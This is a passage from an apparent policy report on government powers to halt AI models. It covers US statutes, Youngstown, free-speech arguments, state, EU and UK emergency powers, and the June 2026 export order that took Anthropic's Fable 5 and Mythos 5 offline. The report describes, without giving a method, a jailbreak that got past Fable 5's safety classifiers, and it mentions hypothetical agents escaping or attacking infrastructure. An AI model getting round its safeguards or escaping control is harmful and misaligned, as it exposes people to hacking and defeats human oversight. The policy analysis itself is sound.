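The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. The FASCSA designation remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*), while Lin's injunction blocks the other measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge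 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

In her ruling, Lin faulted officials for announcing a decision first and assembling the reasons later. An emergency shutdown order would be much easier to defend in court if officials had written down the evidence, and the milder options they had rejected, before they sent it. Lin also noted that the government had shown no urgency that could justify skipping a hearing. If an AI system were attacking hospitals, officials could probably act first and give the company a hearing afterwards.

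The D.C. Circuit was more deferential even before its final ruling, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during an active conflict. Courts could show similar deference to a president who halted a model in wartime.

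Unrebutted evidence in the case also indicated that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A shutdown order addressed only to the developer would therefore leave those copies running.

### Acting without a statute

If no statute fits, the president might claim the power directly from the Constitution. The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, with a steel strike hours away and American troops fighting in Korea, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 2 June that he had no power to do so.

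Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard framework for analysing such orders. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject, and described three situations. Each would apply differently to an order halting a domestic training run.

- Congress has authorised the order. The president's power is then at its greatest. A halt would belong here if the Defense Production Act, for example, really covered it, so the lawsuit would mostly be about how to read that Act.
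- Congress has been silent. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on how pressing events are. An order without a statute would probably fall here today. If an agent were already disabling power stations, the president could add that he has long had the authority to repel sudden attacks. He could hardly say that about a model that had merely done badly in a safety test.
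- Congress has refused the power, openly or by implication. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb". A developer would argue that Congress confined the export law to exports and the power over wires to wartime, and so ruled out a peacetime halt at home. This is arguable, but not obviously right, because Congress wasn't thinking about AI when it drew those limits.

Truman lost partly because Congress had decided in 1947 not to give presidents the power to seize factories. Rejecting the AI Kill Switch Act could have a similar effect. A court can infer very little from the bill while it is in committee. But if Congress voted it down, a president who then ordered a halt on his own authority would be in a weaker position than if nobody had proposed it.

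Anthropic also made a *Youngstown* argument, the only claim Lin rejected outright. She held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his authority when he told federal agencies to stop using its products. That ruling gives a president little support for ordering a shutdown, because choosing what the government uses is very different from telling a private company to switch off its computers.

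The courts also took time to stop Truman. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks, but a higher court suspended that ruling, and the government kept the mills for most of the eight weeks until the Supreme Court ruled against him. An unlawful AI halt could likewise last long enough to achieve its purpose or cause harm.

### Whether a model is speech

A developer could also object that a shutdown violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It would argue that a company expresses itself when it decides how its model should answer, and that users have a right to receive the answers. Federal appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, including in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), where a law professor wanted to publish encryption programs online despite export controls. American courts are especially hostile to orders that prevent speech in advance. In 1971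 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would endanger national security.

However, judges distinguish between what code expresses and what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. By the same reasoning, stopping an AI agent from breaking into computers would restrict conduct rather than speech. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida heard a case about the death of a teenager who had used the chatbot service Character.AI, and declined at that stage of the lawsuit to rule that the chatbot's output was speech.

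Courts can uphold restrictions even on protected speech if the security interest is strong enough. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Congress had debated that law at length and given the company 270 days to comply, while a shutdown order might give an AI developer an hour. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. So a court may block publication when the feared harm is catastrophic, but the order becomes useless once the material is public. An order against a model whose weights anyone can download would be useless for the same reason.

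The objection is strong if the government withdraws a public chatbot because it dislikes the answers, and weak if officials stop an escaped agent for a few days. Halting a training run falls in between, since the unfinished model has no audience yet. Lin's First Amendment ruling in the Anthropic case has a firmer legal basis because it protects what the company's own people said in public, so it would apply even if courts decided that a model's output is not speech.

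### What governors can do

State governors have emergency powers that don't depend on exports, foreign threats or war. The Cato Institute points out that many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. Texas law lists a "cybersecurity event" among its examples. A governor who declares a disaster can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor could therefore plausibly claim the authority to take control of a data centre in the state, including one where an American company was training a model, and the order could take effect the same day.

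No governor has tried to use emergency powers to halt an AI system. An order would apply only within the state, so a company could move a model's work to a data centre elsewhere. The company could also sue, arguing that the order interferes with interstate commerce or federal policy. Some states have cut back governors' emergency powers since the COVID-19 pandemic began. In 2021, for instance, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

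In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused approvals of new data centre connections to the electricity grid. Data centres already running kept their power. A pause like this can delay the construction of future computing capacity, but it can't interrupt a training run or an agent already at work. Whether anyone may cut off power to a running site is a separate legal question.

In the table, "untested" means that no American government has used the power for that purpose against an AI system.

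| Power | Delay a release | Withdraw a model | Stop a training run | Close a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | For foreign users; untested | Used in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals | Only by excluding foreign staff; untested | No |
| IEEPA | Needs a foreign threat and interest; untested | Needs a foreign threat and interest; untested | Needs a foreign threat and interest; untested | Needs a foreign threat and interest; untested |
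| Defense Production Act | Doubtful; untested | Doubtful; untested | Arguable; untested | Arguable; untested |
| Section 706 | No | By cutting connections, in war or threat of war; untested | Doubtful; untested | Arguable in war or threat of war; untested |
| Supply-chain designation | No | From government work only; used in 2026 | No | No |
| Court injunction | If the release would break a law; untested | If its use breaks a law; untested | If the run breaks a law; untested | If its operation breaks a law; untested |
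| Governor's emergency powers | Doubtful; untested | Within the state at most; untested | Within the state; untested | Within the state; untested |
| President acting without a statute | Very doubtful; untested | Doubtful unless an attack is under way; untested | Doubtful unless an attack is under way; untested | Doubtful unless an attack is under way; untested |

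## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Export controls are the only power in the table that has forced a frontier model offline for all users. The Commerce Department used them against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing scheme for AI models.

### The executive order of 2 June

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had seemed ready to sign a nearly identical text in late May but abruptly postponed it. The final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with hacking. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where the government and AI companies would coordinate finding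 and fixing software flaws.

The same three agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary procedure for the most capable models. The NSA's director would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

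The order specified that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) therefore treats the action of 12 June as a broken promise, and critics cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) called it a licensing system by another name. That is a fair description of the policy, but the order left legal room for the action because the disclaimer covered only one section and another clause preserved agencies' existing powers.

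The voluntary procedure was not due until 1 August. When concerns arose in June, the government and the companies had not agreed on how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards had to be to justify withdrawing the model.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but considered it too good at hacking for a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the programme strained relations with Washington. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of them was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and the NSA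 was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards.

Two people close to Anthropic said the government knew the release was coming. One told Axios that the company had given notice several times and nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The other told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

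Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 would point out software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have withheld. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

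Two sources familiar with Amazon described it that way to Herrera and Nolan. A person quoted in Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) says instead that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Fortune (2026) could not establish which version was right. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who complained, and Axios counted calls from at least five companies besides Amazon on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

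| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the flaw |
| 12 June, morning | Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles meet with other officials |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, by the company's account |
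| 12 June, 5.21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The decision took about a day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Quartz (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, likewise reports that Trump authorised the order himself.

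The two sides disagree about how much notice Anthropic got. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Part of the disagreement may come from difficulty reaching Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Officials told Cai and Haslett he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic flatly denies. A person close to the company says officials first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes.

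Amodei then took part in three calls with Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick and others. He argued that the flaw was narrow but did not persuade them. The privacy association IAPP quoted a description of the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". But even if officials began asking early that morning, the company had less than a working day to respond. The letter arrived less than three hours after the 90 minutes ran out.

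### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

An official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In it, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off, but he threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking the licence requirement, which applied until further notice.

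American citizens could legally have kept using the models, but the deemed-export rule treated access by a Canadian engineer living in Ohio as an export. Anthropic could have used internet addresses to block whole countries, but an address shows roughly where someone is, not their nationality. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Perhaps it could have collected passports eventually, but hardly in one evening, since it says the product had reached hundreds of millions of people.

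The US official told Axios that after reading the letter, Amodei called Lutnick to say that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. So the department deliberately used its power over exports to force a domestic shutdown, which that power does not directly provide for.

The letter took both models offline because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were Americans. A developer that had already checked every customer's nationality could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving Americans. If the government relied on such letters, companies would have a reason to check identities in advance, and later letters might then cut off far fewer users.

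Lawyers doubted that the power reached this far. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein points out that the House would hardly have thought this necessary if the law already covered remote use of American software.

When the models went offline, developers' automated work stopped partway through tasks, and companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

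### Whether Fable 5 was dangerous

The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so most of what the public knows about the letter comes from reporters who saw copies. Reuters, carried by Dawn, says Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Bloomberg's reporters, carried by Business Standard, found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible, because Lutnick said whom he was worried about but not why he thought Fable 5 would help them.

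Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, who was advising Trump at the time, as writing that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof". Axios reported that the government also ran its own tests.

Anthropic gave a very different account of the same report, based on how Fable 5's safeguards work. Several classifiers run alongside the model. These are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets past a classifier may therefore reach only material in this margin, and Anthropic calls that a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour,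 and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic classes Amazon's finding as minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, posted on 30 June 2026, it reports testing weaker models on the same material. Three of them, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic lists could do the same, down to Claude Haiku 4.5.

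The only evidence for these results is Anthropic's own account, which had changed slightly. On 12 June, the company described a demonstration that identified a few minor, already known flaws. It first mentioned the exploit code in its 30 June post. The company may simply have studied the report more closely by then, but the addition makes the original finding sound less trivial.

Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic showed it to her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. In her view, AI models need to answer such questions for defenders to keep up with attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The signers know the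 field, but people who defend networks also had a practical interest in getting the models back.

If the tests are accurate, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they could not have got elsewhere. Officials worried more broadly that the same method might also unlock the hacking skills that set Mythos apart. Anthropic says the method did not unlock them. The Center for AI Safety explains why a government might be reluctant to take Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic itself had decided that the version without safeguards was too dangerous for the public, so if people can easily get around the safeguards, the public version may be dangerous too.

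Anthropic conceded part of this. It said, as it had when it released the model, that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It concluded that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". One could also conclude that a company should not release a model it considers dangerous if it expects the safeguards to fail. Anthropic answers that it combines several layers of protection and monitors use closely so it can detect and stop successful attacks. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage an attacker could do before being stopped, and nobody has published an estimate.

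The public evidence favors Anthropic's argument about Amazon's particular finding, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, because the government did not publish its own.

### The repair and what it proves

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the report. It says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique. If 1% of attempts succeeded independently, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The protection therefore depends a good deal on the claim that successful attempts don't help attackers.

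The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the classifier can't have made anyone much safer unless Opus 4.8 refuses such requests. If the classifier did make people much safer, the original finding was more serious than Anthropic says.

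The company adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the Commerce Department had little reason to take the model offline. But the US official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw that needs fixing. CAISI could settle the matter by publishing its results, but according to reports cited by the Center for AI Safety, administration officials told CAISI in early June to stop making its evaluations public.

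### Nineteen days to come back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, led much of the technical discussion, which eventually included the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, Cairncross's office and the White House science office. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible.

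The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, Tech Policy Press reports. Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

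*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick set out what Anthropic had agreed to do in return. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

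The company described its own commitments in more detail. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to provide staff to work with the government's testers. It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse to officials, and set aside computing power for joint research. It also offered to help develop a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

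Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its draft has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
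- Discoverability: how easily somebody could learn the technique.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain, but it might score fairly high for ease because Anthropic had described the method as simple. The draft did not explain how to combine the scores or what result would justify a halt. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it did not promise to withdraw the model.

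Still, a shared severity scale would have helped in June. Bessent and Amodei argued about whether the flaw was serious without agreeing on what "serious" meant. With a scale, they could have argued about whether weaker models really matched Fable 5, which a test can answer.

### How well the government acted

The order was fast compared with most of the precedents. The government sent the letter about a day after Jassy's warning, and Anthropic complied in less than five hours. American regulators took about 85 hours to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash. But this case was easy because the warning came from a chief executive whom the Treasury secretary would listen to, Anthropic had full control of both models, and it obeyed. All of these conditions might be absent if an agent had escaped to someone else's computers.

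Whether officials should have waited for a proper check depends on what could have gone wrong in the meantime. Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy called, and Anthropic says it had received no report of a bypass that led to harm, which favours a short delay. But if Amazon's staff could find the method within two days, a hostile intelligence service could too. The agencies then took more than two weeks to satisfy themselves, so a weekend's investigation might not have settled the question.

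The administration's defenders have a reasonable case. Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic to repair the flaw or pull the model, and that the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to repair the flaw or paused access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who accused the company of "recklessness" in its response. Anthropic was judging the safety of its own product shortly after filing for a stock market listing. Officials need some way to stop a developer they suspect of playing down a risk, and this halt was undone within three weeks.

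The order did not fit the flaw, which weakens that argument. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners. A separate worry about China better explains why Mythos 5 was included. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If it was a real motive, Anthropic spent the first days answering only part of the government's concern. The letter also barred the company's foreign researchers from the models, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them might have been needed to repair the flaw.

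Secrecy made the government's good faith hard to judge. Officials told Axios that they singled out Anthropic because no other model was as capable as Mythos, and Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon's dispute with the company. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever", which added to suspicions of a vendetta. Just Security argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models might face the same treatment. In a letter described by Rep. Liccardo's office, House members from both parties asked Lutnick what analysis had preceded the order and whether Anthropic's system differed from other AI tools.

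The government was no more transparent about ending the shutdown than about starting it. Officials never said publicly what Anthropic had to achieve, and the company needed approval from one agency after another. It also had to make promises, unrelated to Amazon's finding, about models it had not yet released, and with two of its main products offline, it was in a poor position to refuse.

### The order as a precedent

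On the day the order took both models offline, Anthropic still said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it said this order met none of those conditions. OpenAI, which had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, also objected to reviewing models case by case.

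Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown was the kind of thing that can happen to countries that rely too heavily on certain models. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". Officials had justified the order partly by rivalry with China, but it also gave allies a reason to buy less American AI.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned that an export order used in this way becomes a permanent tool, which any administration could use against a company it finds inconvenient without showing actual harm. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said later in the year that the government would probably impose such controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The Cato Institute, which reports the remark, objects that nobody has defined cooperation, and that the government does not have to publish its reasons or meet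 any fixed threshold before it acts. A president could therefore punish a company for its opinions and give security as the reason.

Michael's condition is also a poor guide to danger. A company can cooperate fully and still lose control of a model. Anthropic, by contrast, argued with the government for hours about a flaw that hardly mattered, according to Anthropic's own tests.

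## What the European Union, the United Kingdom and China can already order

In June 2026 the developer's own government issued the order. European and British officials would more often be dealing with a company whose staff, servers and model weights are mostly in the United States or China. China has leading developers of its own and broad powers over them, but has published little about how it would use those powers in an AI emergency.

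### How the EU can withdraw a model

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It does so through its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. A French minister who wanted to use the Act to take a model off the market would have to persuade the Commission.

1. Request information. The Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. The European Commission's summary of *Article 91* adds that each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

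2. Evaluate the model. The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 92*, it can require access to the model, including the source code. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. An evaluation can follow an unsatisfactory answer to an information request, but the AI Office can also begin one directly to investigate a systemic risk.

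3. Request measures. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

4. Impose a fine. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer can incur a fine for ignoring any of the earlier requests, so they are less optional than they sound.

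The Act leaves the timing almost entirely to the Commission, which sets the deadline for handing over information or access. No article limits how long an evaluation may take or sets a deadline for a company to withdraw a model after a request.

The Commission might be able to skip most of the sequence. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission requests measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". This is odd, because withdrawal is the harsher measure. A developer would probably argue in court that withdrawing a model without testing it first is disproportionate.

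The developer also has a right to be heard. The AI Act borrows this right from the EU's rules on product safety, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. If a measure is too urgent to wait, officials can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. This exception is the nearest thing the Act has to an emergency procedure for general-purpose models.

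The AI Act does not expressly empower the Commission to order interim measures against such a model during an investigation. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, does. The AI Act also lets authorities act provisionally against a dangerous AI *system*, meaning a product such as a chatbot, if its operator fails to correct the problem by a deadline of at most 15 working days. The AI Office now supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes. Perhaps it could therefore provisionally suspend a developer's chatbot, but other companies' products might still use the same model.

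A withdrawal or recall would also do little about a model the developer hasn't released. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If she is right, the Commission could ask a developer to reduce the risks of an internal prototype, but Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can make that request.

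### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, as complaining that Europe had met the incident with "silence". An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

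In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Arab48 instead links the figure of more than 30 to the safety questions, and reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not named them.

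In September a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were responsible and which cases were in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

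These questions came 96 days after the powers began. By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model or a request to withdraw one. That pace is defensible for incidents that were already over, and it doesn't show how fast officials would move during an attack. But the Commission was still counting incidents in November, so it would have had trouble choosing which model to withdraw.

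### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A European regulator took a leading chatbot offline before the AI Act became law. On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

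The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under an urgency procedure, subject to confirmation by the other members. He relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that allows authorities to restrict or ban a company's use of personal data. In addition to the leak, he objected that he found no legal basis for using people's data to train the model and no check on users' ages.

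OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy within about a day of the order. The order did not expressly require it to switch off the service, but ChatGPT couldn't work without processing what Italians typed. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic worked in a similar way three years later. Unlike Anthropic, though, OpenAI only had to know where its users were, so it could block Italian internet addresses and keep serving everyone else.

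On 11 April the Garante said that before ChatGPT could return, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, give people ways to object and introduce age checks. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, 29 days after the order. This was slower than Fable 5's return, but the Garante published its order, reasons and conditions, so outsiders could judge them.

The case is good evidence that a regulator can use a general law to act within days. It is a weaker precedent for stopping an AI system that attacks a power grid, because a data-protection authority has to find a misuse of personal data before it can act. In 2023 OpenAI had no European headquarters, so any national authority could act alone. Since February 2024 OpenAI has provided its European service through an Irish company, and the Irish authority now takes the lead. Other national authorities can still impose urgent measures on their own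 territory for up to three months.

### Britain's emergency powers

In Britain the broadest existing power is in Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. It defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, and disruption to communications, health services, or supplies of money, energy or water. The event can occur outside the United Kingdom.

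Emergency regulations normally come from the King, acting on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the prime minister, another secretary of state or the Treasury commissioners can make them. Whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that:

- an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen;
- the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce its effects;
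- the need for them is urgent;
- their effect is proportionate and compatible with human rights.

Ministers don't have to use an existing law first if that would risk serious delay or might not work well enough. This matters for AI because it is unclear which other British law would apply.

The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They could forbid a data centre to run a particular model, or let officials confiscate its hardware. They can also allow a minister to give orders orally, so once they were in force, a phone call could bind a company. But the penalties are light. A person who disobeys faces at most three months in prison or a fine from a magistrates' court, and a fine might not deter a large developer.

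Ministers must present the regulations to Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is on a break that would last more than five days after the regulations are made, it must return within those five days. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. A court can strike down the regulations for violating human rights, whether or not Parliament has approved them.

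An AI agent that was disabling hospital computers would almost certainly count as an emergency. The Hugging Face break-in probably would not, because it caused no serious damage to people in Britain. A worrying test of an unreleased model at a London laboratory is a harder case, because ministers would have to believe that serious harm was about to occur, and a test result rarely shows when a model might escape or what it would do next. The Act is therefore more useful for responding to an attack already under way than for acting on the weak early warnings that might allow officials to prevent one.

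No government made emergency regulations under the Act in its first twenty years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and the Coronavirus Act instead.

The UK government has shown little enthusiasm for a dedicated power to shut down AI. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones argues that ministers lack clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown, and has proposed one as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson replied in September 2026 that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access at home would not stop people from developing or misusing models abroad. That is a fair point about models running abroad, but a poor reason for being unable to stop one running in Britain. Clement-Jones is right that no statute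 expressly provides for an AI shutdown, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is probably broad enough for ministers to create the power once an emergency is obvious.

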